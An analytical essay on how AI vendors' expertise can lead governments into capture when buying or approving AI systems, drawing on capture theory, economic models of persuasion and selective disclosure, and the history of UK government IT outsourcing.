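# Vendor-supplied expertise and capture in government decisions about deploying AI

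## What does it mean for a government to be captured by its advisers?

Governments make two kinds of decision about deploying artificial intelligence, both called "deployment decisions" here. As users, they choose systems for their own work, such as a chatbot for a tax authority's helpline or software that sorts hospital patients by urgency. As gatekeepers, they decide whether to permit, delay or block a company's release of a system to everybody else. The hardest release decisions concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Both kinds of decision require technical knowledge that officials often lack. Vendors, the firms that sell AI systems or services built on them, have plenty of this knowledge, but they also profit when a government decides to buy or approve a system.

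An official who is buying an AI system usually hears from the seller first, through demonstrations and the bid. Consultants may draft the requirements or compare the offers, and some of them hope to install whatever the agency picks. Staff on secondment (a temporary posting from another organisation, which often keeps paying them and holds a job open for their return) may work in the buying team alongside the agency's own engineers, if it has any. Academics review plans and serve on committees. A gatekeeper hears from much the same people, but the seller has more influence because the developer built the model, knows how it behaved in training, and writes the safety claim, a statement that the system will not cause a named harm under stated conditions. In-house experts and academics are then important because somebody has to read that claim critically.

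When a government gets most of its knowledge from a party with a stake in the decision, political scientists and economists worry about capture, in which an industry's own actions steadily shift public decisions away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Capture does not require bribes or threats, though the word suggests them, and an adviser who contributes to it may believe everything they tell the government.

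### From interests to information and status

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The reasoning is that a handful of firms each stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, so they pay for lobbyists and lawyers, while millions of consumers each lose too little for more than a few to fight it. In the standard example, established firms obtain a licensing rule that newcomers cannot meet. Most people who complain of regulatory capture in AI still mean this, though later scholars widened the idea to include rules that are too weak and public bodies other than regulators.

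Stigler's account explains capture through interests and money, which leaves out the honest official who wants the right answer but depends on others for the facts. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner addressed part of that gap with the concept of information capture, in which regulated parties gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. This can happen even when every document is accurate. An agency with four engineers and a ten-thousand-page filing to review will rely on the filer's summary, and a consumer group with no engineers may drop out of the proceeding. Other writers have since extended the term to the selection of information, since a firm that reports only its successes can mislead without stating a falsehood.

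Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for traces of information capture in the written comments that anyone may send to a US federal agency about a proposed rule or a request for information. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 such notices about AI and counted the sources that each comment cited. Businesses were the largest group of commenters but cited less than most others. Comments from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and university comments cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues found little support for the view that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

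That result weakens the simplest version of the worry, in which companies overwhelm agencies with footnotes, but it shows little beyond that. The team excluded the reports that commenters attached to their submissions, which could contain much of the material, and a public docket does not record private briefings. Tran and colleagues also note that industry has an enormous advantage over the other groups in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

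Officials also get information from other people, and they trust some people more than others. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* uses this observation to explain why several US agencies spent most of two decades giving the financial sector what it wanted. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, helped those banks enter new lines of business and blocked states that tried to restrain them. According to the economics publication ProMarket, Kwak's explanation rests on group identity, status and social relationships. Regulators lean towards the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people they think are cleverer or more successful than themselves, and people they know.

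Cultural capture is hard to demonstrate because it can produce the same outcomes as the older sort of capture without any corruption. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the difficulty is distinguishing it from "plain old ideology", such as an official's sincere belief in light regulation. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded this difficulty to his critics. He wrote that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children are hard to find.

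### The agency as a customer

Most of this literature is about regulators, but a government that buys technology can become similarly dependent on its supplier. *Vendor capture and the limits of fast government reform* (Burton, 2025) calls this vendor capture. Burton, who monitored the modernisation of the US tax service's computer systems while working at the Treasury, describes agencies that can no longer carry out their mission without a particular contractor, because the contractor has taken over knowledge and decisions that belong to government. The contractor then uses its position to make itself even harder to replace and to charge more.

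Burton divides vendor capture into technological, intellectual and psychological forms. In technological capture, the vendor controls the system, and the agency lacks the technical means or the legal right to run what it paid for. His example is the "managed service", a system that the vendor owns and administers, which he compares to a locked room to which only the vendor has a key.

Intellectual capture comes from a lack of knowledge. An agency may have every right to inspect a product and still employ nobody who understands it. Burton describes an agency that was acquiring network hardware for covert military operations but did not know how to check it for security weaknesses. The agency had the vendor write and perform the test, which the product passed.

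Psychological capture happens when officials become attached to a vendor. Burton once monitored a fairly simple federal system whose contract was about to expire, and he found that its managers could not imagine another firm running it. The system had been crashing, but one manager gave the vendor credit for fixing it, telling Burton that the vendor had been on the phone all night and asking what small business would do that.

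These are one former official's recollections, mostly of agencies and firms he does not name. They illustrate the forms of capture but don't show how common those forms are. The hardware test does, however, have a close parallel when the government acts as gatekeeper. A regulator is in roughly the same position as that agency if it cannot examine a frontier model itself and so accepts an evaluation (a structured test of what a system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do) that the developer designed and scored.

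### Telling capture from influence

Under the definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), regulation is captured only when it turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, does so consistently or repeatedly, and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). This is a stricter standard than many claims of capture meet. Carpenter and Moss complained that after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and a run of industrial disasters, observers seemed to find capture everywhere, seldom with solid evidence.

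This gives a three-part test for capture. Whoever alleges it must first give a defeasible account of what the public interest required, meaning one that evidence or argument could overturn. They must then show that policy shifted away from that standard in the industry's favour, and that the industry's own action caused the shift.

Suppose a health ministry buys a patient-sorting system that turns out to be unreliable. To show capture, a critic would first have to say what the public interest required, perhaps a certain error rate at the lowest price, and consider any reply from the ministry that patients were dying in the queue and speed mattered more. The critic would then have to show that the ministry chose a worse system than that standard required, and that it did so because of something the vendor did, such as drafting the tender. Even then, one bad purchase would not be capture, because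 the definition requires a pattern.

The definition's mention of intent is hard to reconcile with cultural and psychological capture, where a firm may do little more than be competent and pleasant to deal with. But a firm can intend to influence a decision without intending to deceive anyone. A company that sincerely believes its product is the best, and works hard to persuade officials of this, meets this part of the definition without lying.

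Much of the evidence offered for capture does not prove it. A meeting between an official and a lobbyist shows only that they were in contact. If a rule matches a company's wishes, the company may simply have been right. Career history is weak evidence too. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions, then left just over a year later to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They grant that capture is plausible in this case, but compare the evidence to neighbours having seen a father and son argue bitterly a few days before the father was murdered. The police should take an interest in the son, but no court should convict him because of the argument.

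Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to a letter that scholars of capture have quoted for decades. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, under which a federal commission supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Many writers have treated the letter as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only one potentially interested observer's prediction.

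This strict test is especially hard to apply to technical advice. An agency that gets its facts from a vendor can seldom say what it would have decided with better ones, so the comparison the test requires is often unavailable where dependence is greatest. Failure to prove capture is therefore little reassurance. But capture comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter conclude that it is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", so we can still ask how much a given agency depends on a given firm, and for what.

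### The channels AI companies use

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues carried out one of the first systematic studies of these questions in AI, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They held 17 interviews with policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They approached nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in US policy on general-purpose AI.

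| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding and equipping researchers who inform policy | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
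| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Information overload, the closest of these to Wagner's original idea, comes last. The interviewees worried far more about who frames the question. Several described companies presenting regulation as a handicap in a race with China, or publishing their own safety policies early enough for these to become the template for later rules. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to disputing a strategy with the military when the military produces all the statistics.

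The same staffer said that companies can support academics whose sincere views already suit them, and do not need to pay anyone to change their mind. This shifts the range of expert opinion that reaches officials, even though each expert says only what they believe. University researchers also depend on companies for the computing power they need to work on large models, which influences what they study.

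Wei and colleagues did not sample at random, and interviewees who choose from a prepared table may overlook whatever the table omits. More importantly, most of the interviewees did not think that capture had already occurred in US policy on general-purpose AI. The study therefore describes the routes of influence that informed people saw in early 2024, before any of the three jurisdictions it touches on (the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union) was enforcing rules for general-purpose models. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a larger and later count, catalogued 249 cases of 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles around four events between 2023 and 2025. It has a related limit, because news stories are a good record of what companies tried but a poorer guide to what governments would otherwise have done.

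People who agree that AI policy is open to capture disagree about what capture would do to it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that rules would be too weak or absent. By contrast, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf warned in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that powerful organisations could use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. In the abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, he says AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. Dickinson, who opposes most technology-specific legislation, takes from Metcalf three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, a knowledge gap between firms and regulators, and concentrated resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to the leading firms, which recommend their own internal practices as the responsible standard. Competitors with less money or a different technical design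 then struggle to comply.

Analysts at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, add that sincere safety campaigners can make capture easier by making a moral case for rules that incumbents want for commercial reasons. Economists call this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from bans on selling alcohol. The institute proposes replacing public rules with private governance, but private auditors and standards bodies also depend on industry, and the interviewees in the 2024 study thought they were open to the same pressures.

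Those interviews provide limited evidence of how likely Metcalf's scenario is, since only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy against competitors. One said that companies were not yet seeking such protection because they had not commercialised their products, a reason that no longer applies. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Metcalf's argument is about susceptibility to capture and does not show that any existing safety rule resulted from it.

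A developer can also gain from talk of safety without any strict rule. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies' evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques (methods meant to make a model behave as intended) serve as tools for influencing the law. Tran and colleagues read its argument as showing that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour the firms. An official therefore cannot detect capture from whether an adviser asks for more regulation or less, because either request may serve the adviser and either may be good advice.

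### Why officials listen to sellers

Governments consult sellers because sellers know their systems best. Dickinson distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that officials lack. The first is general expertise, which a government could in principle hire, although US auditors reported a "severe shortage" of federal staff with it in 2025. The second is knowledge of how a particular system behaves in use, how its makers adjusted it, and what they sacrificed in doing so. Much of this second kind is unwritten, so even a ministry with excellent engineers would have to ask the people who did the work.

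The legal scholar Reiss (2014) makes a broader case for close relationships between agencies and industry. She argues that they can improve an agency's information, raise compliance and prevent consequences the agency did not foresee, while adversarial relationships have drawbacks of their own. She asks critics to compare a close relationship with the realistic alternatives. An agency without engineers, for example, may have no account of a system other than the vendor's.

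The useful part of the advice comes mixed with the part that serves the company. The former congressional staffer in the 2024 study recalled a hearing at which former senior officials who had spent years in government working against cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that fitted the company's goals, and they spoke with the same real expertise throughout.

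## How can a seller's advice mislead an honest official?

Economists have several models of advice that is both helpful and self-interested. Most assume an unusually capable official who is honest, knows what the seller wants and discounts the seller's claims accordingly. Even then, the seller can win more approvals than it would if the official knew all the facts. How much the advice distorts the decision depends on whether the seller makes claims that nobody can check, withholds evidence, or chooses which evidence is produced.

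### Claims that nobody can check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for advice that the adviser can give without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when the adviser knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different, the adviser can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. The listener gains more from the advice when the two parties' interests are closer.

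Suppose a tax authority wants to know the share of its offices where an AI assistant would be worth installing, and initially considers every answer from 0 to 100% equally likely. The vendor knows the right figure but wants the authority to choose one ten percentage points higher. If the authority believed any exact figure the vendor gave, the vendor would add ten points to the right one. Once the authority learned to subtract ten, the vendor would add twenty, and the figures would soon be useless to the authority.

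*Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT (Wolitzky 2024) gives a formula for how much information the vendor's advice can convey. In this case the vendor can convey only whether the right figure is below or above 30%. The authority then installs the assistant in 15% or 65% of its offices, the midpoints of the two ranges. A vendor whose right figure is exactly 30% would like 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so vendors on either side of 30% do best by naming the true range. If the vendor wanted only two extra points, its advice could distinguish five ranges: 0–4%, 4–16%, 16–36%, 36–64% and 64–100%. The ranges widen towards the top because the vendor has a motive to overstate the figure. A vendor who wants 25 extra points or more can convey nothing.

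Nobody lies in this exchange, yet the authority may put the assistant in 65% of its offices when 35% would have been right. The vendor can also lose, because the assistant still goes into only 65% of offices when it belongs in 95%.

Many deployment decisions are a yes or no, and the seller wants a yes whatever the truth is. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk then carries no information, because every seller would say whatever made a yes more likely. By this reasoning, a developer's unsupported statement that its model is safe gives an official no information if the developer would profit from release even if the model were unsafe.

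Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) showed that a buyer can still believe a strongly biased seller about some things. In Wolitzky's version of their argument, a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. The seller gains nothing by misreporting which is better, and an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A hospital could therefore trust a vendor about which of its two systems better suits the emergency department, while ignoring its opinion on whether the department needs one. But if the vendor earns slightly more on one system, it may recommend that system for the profit. Wolitzky doubts that these results hold under small changes in what the seller cares about.

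Real sellers also risk lawsuits and lost reputation when they lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, sellers can withhold information but cannot lie.

### Evidence that a seller can withhold

A seller who may stay silent but not lie can hide little from an alert official. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied this case. Suppose every system has a safety grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and its seller can prove the grade or say nothing. If all sellers said nothing, the official would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The average among the silent sellers would then be 2, so sellers with a 3 would publish as well, and after them sellers with a 2. In the end only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, and the official would infer their grade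 from their silence.

This reasoning, which economists call unravelling, fails when the official cannot tell whether the seller has any evidence. Suppose half of all sellers never ran the test. Sellers with a grade of 1 or 2 can then stay silent and pass as untested, and an official who reasons correctly will rate a silent seller's system at about 2.6. Requiring sellers to publish existing results would help only if someone could find out which results exist. Requiring every seller to run the test and report the grade would prevent this, as would a public register of tests begun. Medicine has such registers, and the major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling any patients.

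The official must also know what to ask about. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts found in 1985 that a sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and an interested party's preferences may get the truth from that party alone. Otherwise, the party can still mislead the decision-maker by choosing what to disclose, which is how information capture by selection works. A ministry that has never considered whether a speech-recognition system copes with regional accents will not notice that the vendor's report leaves accents out.

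### A safety test that the seller designs

A seller who must publish every result can still decide which tests to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) illustrate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but chooses whom to question and which forensic tests to order. The example also fits a seller who designs a safety test for a ministry.

The ministry knows that 30% of the systems on offer are safe, and it will deploy one if the chance that it is safe is at least 50%. Without a test it would reject them all, and with a perfect test it would deploy 30 in every 100. The seller's best test passes every safe system and three in seven of the unsafe ones. It might do this by including scenarios that expose four sevenths of the unsafe systems and omitting those that would catch the rest. Of 100 systems, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones then pass. The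 ministry knows how the test works and calculates the chance that a system which passed is safe:

(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for the ministry to deploy the systems that pass, so it deploys 60 in 100, and half of those are unsafe. No other test would sell more systems. If the test were more lenient, fewer than 50% of the systems that passed would be safe, and the ministry would ignore the result. If it were stricter, fewer systems would pass, and the seller would lose sales.

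A threshold of 50% makes sense for a ministry that gains £50m from deploying a safe system and loses £50m from deploying an unsafe one. Its 60 deployments bring 30 gains and 30 losses, so on average it is no better off than if it had bought nothing. With a perfect test, it would have deployed only the 30 safe systems and gained £1.5bn.

A more demanding ministry gets better evidence. If an unsafe system would cost nine times what a safe one is worth, the ministry needs to be 90% confident that a system is safe before approving it. The test that best serves the seller then passes only 33 systems in 100, about three of them unsafe. Kamenica and Gentzkow note in a footnote that a decision-maker who can commit in advance to refusing whenever any doubt remains can force the seller to reveal everything. Such a rule is hard to keep because a promising system will eventually arrive with evidence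 that falls slightly short.

The 60% figure rests on the strong assumption that the seller chooses a test before seeing the outcome and that the ministry learns both the design and the result. Drug trials come close to meeting this assumption, but a developer who runs ten tests in private and submits the most flattering one violates it unless the ministry knows about the other nine. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the seller a larger gain, so 60% is a ceiling when the official reasons correctly. That ceiling does not hold for an official who takes "passed" to mean "safe".

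A blurred test helps a seller when a decision flips at a threshold, as approvals and purchases do, but sellers do not always want one. In another of the paper's examples, a politician picks a policy on a sliding scale, and a lobby's preferred policy depends partly on what is best for the public. The lobby then does best by commissioning either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how much weight it gives to the public's interest. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this contrasts with the observation that industry-funded studies often favour the industry. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that sponsors may distort results afterwards, or that real incentives may differ from those in the example.

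### What a second test is worth

Now suppose the ministry runs its own test on every system that passed the seller's, and that this test passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Of the 60 systems tested, 27 safe and 6 unsafe ones pass, so the ministry can be about 82% confident (27 ÷ 33) that a system that passes both tests is safe. The ministry deploys those 33 and rejects the other 27, including three that were safe.

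For each system that passed the seller's test, the second test brings an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.9 × £50m, or £22.5m, and an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 × £50m, or £5m, which leaves a net expected gain of £17.5m. Deploying on the seller's test alone was worth nothing on average, so the ministry should pay at most £17.5m for the second test on each such system.

This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors, but the errors may be related if, for instance, both tests draw on the same published questions. The ministry's test passes 20% of unsafe systems, which is 14 of the original 70. If the errors are unrelated, only six of those 14 also passed the seller's test. If the errors overlap completely, all 14 did, so confidence in a system that passes both tests falls to about 66%, and the second test is worth £10.8m per system.

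The calculation also assumes that the seller does not adapt. A seller who knows about the second test can redesign the first, and the method in *Bayesian Persuasion* extends to a buyer who gathers further information. The ministry will deploy a system that passes its own test if it was at least 18% confident beforehand that the system was safe, and one that fails if it was at least 89% confident. The seller's best response is a test with two grades, where the top grade leaves the ministry 89% confident and the lower grade leaves it 18% confident. About 17 systems in 100 get the top grade, 15 of them safe, and the ministry deploys them all. The other 83 get the lower grade, and the ministry deploys the 27 that pass its own test. The seller places 44 systems, compared with 33 under its original test.

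For every 100 systems on offer, the ministry's position in each case is as follows.

| Evidence the ministry has | Safe systems deployed | Unsafe systems deployed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's test alone | 30 | 30 | £0 |
| Seller's test, then its own, with unrelated errors | 27 | 6 | £1,050m |
| Seller's test, then its own, with fully overlapping errors | 27 | 14 | £650m |
| Seller's test redesigned around the ministry's own | 28.5 | 15.5 | £650m |
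| Its own test alone | 27 | 14 | £650m |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | £1,500m |

With overlapping errors or an adapting seller, the ministry earns exactly what its own test would have brought without any help from the seller.

A seller might instead learn what the second test contains and tune the system to pass it. If half of the unsafe systems then passed, the second test would be worth £10m per system, and if 90% did, it would be worth nothing. The example also treats the test's error rates as known, although measuring them can take a great many trials.

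### Do rival sellers correct one another?

A ministry that cannot run its own test might hope that competing sellers will expose each other's weaknesses, and theory supports this hope when the sellers' interests conflict. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, studied advisers with exactly opposed preferences and found that in most such cases everything is revealed. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals who want the same customer and finds that each discloses more about its own offer as the number of rivals grows.

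This account also has some laboratory support. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye had participants play the seller and the buyer. With a single seller, the results strongly supported Kamenica and Gentzkow's prediction that the seller would choose a blurred test and the buyer would go along with it. Two competing sellers revealed more in total than one did.

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) analysed a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. In their model, consulting both always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction.

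Sellers of AI often compete over whose product an authority should choose, while all wanting it to buy AI from someone. Three vendors bidding to automate a tax helpline each have reason to mention that a rival's chatbot invents tax rules, but none has reason to mention that clearer forms might reduce the number of calls at lower cost. Inviting a fourth bidder would help the authority compare products but not decide whether it needs one. The same problem arises in the worked example if a consultant who hopes to install the system joins the seller in advising the ministry. Once the seller has chosen its best test, any further evidence can only reduce the expected number of deployments, so neither of them wants to produce it.

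Developers seeking permission to release frontier models are rivals, but they share an interest in officials believing that such models are manageable and that existing tests are good enough. This shared interest has limits, since a developer might gain from a rule that held back a competitor and could then supply accurate evidence against that competitor's model, if it had any. In a theoretical paper, *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that competition can increase or reduce disclosure. More competition reliably helps only if, roughly, each adviser can supply whatever the others leave out. A company can buy and test a rival's released product, but it usually cannot test the rival's unreleased model, which is the one officials have to decide about.

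Milgrom and Roberts likewise concluded that competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed official, although strongly opposed interests can partly compensate for these weaknesses. The official therefore needs to hear from people who lose nothing if he or she says no. For the tax helpline, these might include the staff who answer the calls, academics and groups representing taxpayers.

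### Who brings evidence to AI regulators

In the United States, outsiders like these can submit evidence through the public comment process, and the November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues shows who does so on AI. It found that businesses cite fewer sources than most other organisations. It also examined what kinds of sources each group cites and how often commenters rely on their own work.

The team started with 13,698 comments on notices from ten federal agencies. Every notice had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The team removed duplicates and the 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. A language model then extracted the citations. In comments that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the type.

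Business comments relied heavily on websites. For comments of typical length, the expected number of research articles cited was 83% lower than the number of websites, and the number of legal sources was 94% lower. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at about 3.3 times the business rate and government documents at about 2.3 times. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, the low count for businesses understates how much evidence industry as a whole submits.

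The researchers expected companies to cite themselves more than other commenters do, because an earlier study had found this in the food industry's submissions on public health. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade bodies. On this evidence, a regulator worried about one-sided sources should look at particular organisations as well as at industry.

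When companies cited their own research, about 64% of it was preprints (papers released before peer review), compared with 38.5% for universities. The company figure is based on only 117 citations. The study's discussion section says that companies cite their own research most often. This contradicts the study's own counts, in which 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for companies.

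Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used each source, and they could not measure whether the sources influenced regulators. They cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. A count of citations also cannot reveal selective disclosure, because it misses any test result that a company leaves out of its comment.

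## What did outsourcing government IT do to governments' own knowledge?

The official in the economists' models can read a seller's test, estimate its error rates and run another. Governments once employed many people who could do this for computer systems. Margetts and Dunleavy (2024) write in *The political economy of digital government* that civil departments in the English-speaking countries led in large-scale computing into the 1960s. By the 1990s these departments had fallen behind and were handing their IT to contractors, sometimes including whole IT departments.

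UK agencies outsourced IT because they could not match private salaries for programmers and had grown wary of running projects themselves after several well-publicised disasters, according to *The Advent of a 'Digital State' and Government-business Relations* (Bastow, Dunleavy and colleagues, 2000). In 1994 William Waldegrave, the minister responsible for the public service, said IT development was an area "from which it was best for the Government to withdraw". Contractors' share of civil service IT budgets rose from 23% in 1993 to a projected 54% in 2000.

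### How the knowledge leaves

Governments that outsourced IT usually lost their staff first. Bastow and colleagues estimate that more than 17,000 people moved from UK public agencies to IT companies. The Inland Revenue, then the tax authority, transferred almost 2,000 people to the American company EDS. National Savings, a state savings institution, transferred 4,000 of its 4,150 staff to Siemens. European law required the new employer to offer equivalent conditions, which only very large companies could easily do, so the rule narrowed the choice of supplier. By 2000 EDS held 44% of the market in UK government IT contracts worth more than £50m.

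The staff who transferred often kept running the same systems, so an agency might notice little difference at first. But ITPro's *Government, outsourcing and the £3,500 PC* points out that several years into a long contract, a department may no longer be much good at buying IT, because the people and equipment it would learn from belong to the supplier.

Documentation tends to lapse next. An agency with few engineers depends on written descriptions of its systems, but it needs engineers to notice when those descriptions are wrong. Burton, the former US Treasury official, writes that even when a contract requires the vendor to maintain a diagram of the system, the agency may have nobody who can tell that the diagram is out of date or too vague for a rival vendor to use. Most of the federal quality plans he saw required little more than a monthly report delivered on time, and the plan for one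 key software system required only a minimum number of billed hours per month.

Some agencies keep a few exceptional engineers, but Burton found them stretched across several systems and nearly always a year from retirement. Some of these engineers join a vendor for a much higher salary. The agency still needs their knowledge, so it gives the vendor more work, and they return as contractors to work on the same systems.

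An agency that does not understand its current system cannot easily specify the next one, and officials routinely ask vendors to draft the requirements. One manager of a system critical to national security told Burton that nobody on his team knew how it worked. He wanted to hire a particular consulting firm to figure it out and then modernise it, so the firm's own diagnosis would have determined how much work it sold. The agency that let a vendor write and run the security test on the vendor's own hardware was worse off than the ministry in the last section, which at least understood how the seller's test was designed.

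By the time the contract expires, typically after five to eight years, changing supplier has become dangerous. A new supplier would have to take over a poorly documented system that cannot stop running, and the incumbent has no reason to help. Private firms reduce this risk with automated tests, stored alongside the software, that detect any unexpected behaviour after a move. Captured agencies' contracts do not require such tests, so overpaying the incumbent may be the sensible choice.

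Burton also saw unreasonable loyalty to a vendor. The vendor had forged US government documents to help it sell fraudulent encryption devices to a military customer. A federal prosecutor's office showed the customer proof, but the customer insisted that the vendor was trustworthy, and an Army unit spent millions on the devices.

At HMRC, the UK tax authority, auditors have documented much of the sequence that Burton describes. In 2004 HMRC signed a contract called Aspire with the IT company Capgemini, which came to account for 84% of HMRC's technology spending. The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) found that HMRC had assessed Capgemini's bid on a cost of £4.1bn and would have spent £10.4bn by 2017, mostly because it added work and extended the contract by three years. Comparisons with market prices showed that HMRC had paid too much, but it never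 put a significant part of the contract out to competition. It gave up its right to do so, and its right to share in unexpectedly high supplier profits, in return for short-term savings between 2007 and 2009. The auditors concluded that until 2012 HMRC was "overly dependent on the technical capability of the Aspire suppliers", and that this limited its ability to manage the contract commercially.

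HMRC's Aspire contract was due to end in June 2017, but the National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) gave 2020 as the new date for the last phase. Accountancy Age's *HMRC lacks 'the capability' to deal with Aspire switchover, NAO finds* (2016) reported that in March 2016 HMRC ranked the weakness of its own IT organisation among the highest risks of the switchover.

Dependence on its suppliers had left HMRC with much less power to control the price and hold them to account, but Aspire still gave it a reliable service. The auditors found few significant service failures in ten years, and 95% of major projects after April 2008 went live without a high-priority incident. The average employee lost 2,736 minutes to IT outages in 2007–08 but only 387 in 2013–14. When one project disrupted the system that deducts income tax from wages, HMRC blamed its own processes and not its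 suppliers.

### Do dependent governments get worse systems?

A team led by the political scientists Patrick Dunleavy and Helen Margetts compared central government IT in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Japan between 1990 and 2003. *Government IT Performance and the Power of the IT Industry* (2004) explains that the team judged the industry's power in each country by its contracts with government, the dominance of the largest firms, and how much expertise the government had kept. They judged performance by how many projects failed catastrophically or were cancelled, how competitive prices were, and how up to date government systems were relative to private ones.

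The team used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for small numbers of cases. Each country gets a score for how fully it belongs to a category such as "powerful IT industry", instead of a simple yes or no. Countries with more powerful IT industries had clearly worse government IT. In the book that followed, *Digital era governance* (2006), Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues argued that public managers need to keep and develop their own IT expertise. A review collected in LSE's *Journal Reviews of Digital Era Governance* names the Netherlands as the best performer and the United Kingdom as the worst. Dutch agencies split their work into contracts that rarely exceeded $1m, according to Prospect's *Public sector IT failures* (2005), and kept skilled staff to manage them.

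The book covers only seven countries, and its ratings rest on qualitative judgement. Retained expertise is one component of the power index, so the overall association cannot show how much expertise matters apart from contract size or market concentration. The association also doesn't settle which came first, since in Bastow and colleagues' account earlier disasters pushed British agencies towards outsourcing. The book leaves out health and defence, which had some of the largest projects.

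Japan's government had cancelled only one IT project in two decades, although the book groups it with the United Kingdom and Australia as a country with less effective policies. The researchers' explanation, as Prospect reports it, is that failure was unthinkable in Japan, so contractors put in extra resources at a loss and officials let them recover the money later. Japan therefore probably paid higher prices. Prospect quotes the study's conclusion that where industry is stronger, government IT is poorer "in at least one dimension or another". With three dimensions, that claim is fairly easy to satisfy, because a country has to do poorly on only one of them.

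Complex IT projects go wrong in the private sector too. Prospect cites an estimate by the consultancy Standish that 70% miss their deadline, budget or specification. In a New Zealand study that O'Neill reported in the *New Zealand Herald*, 38% of government projects finished on time, on budget and to scope, compared with 31% of private ones. The study did not compare in-house projects with outsourced ones, so it does not contradict Dunleavy and Margetts. But it does suggest that a list of government failures is weak evidence about outsourcing unless someone examines what caused each one.

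### Three failures and their causes

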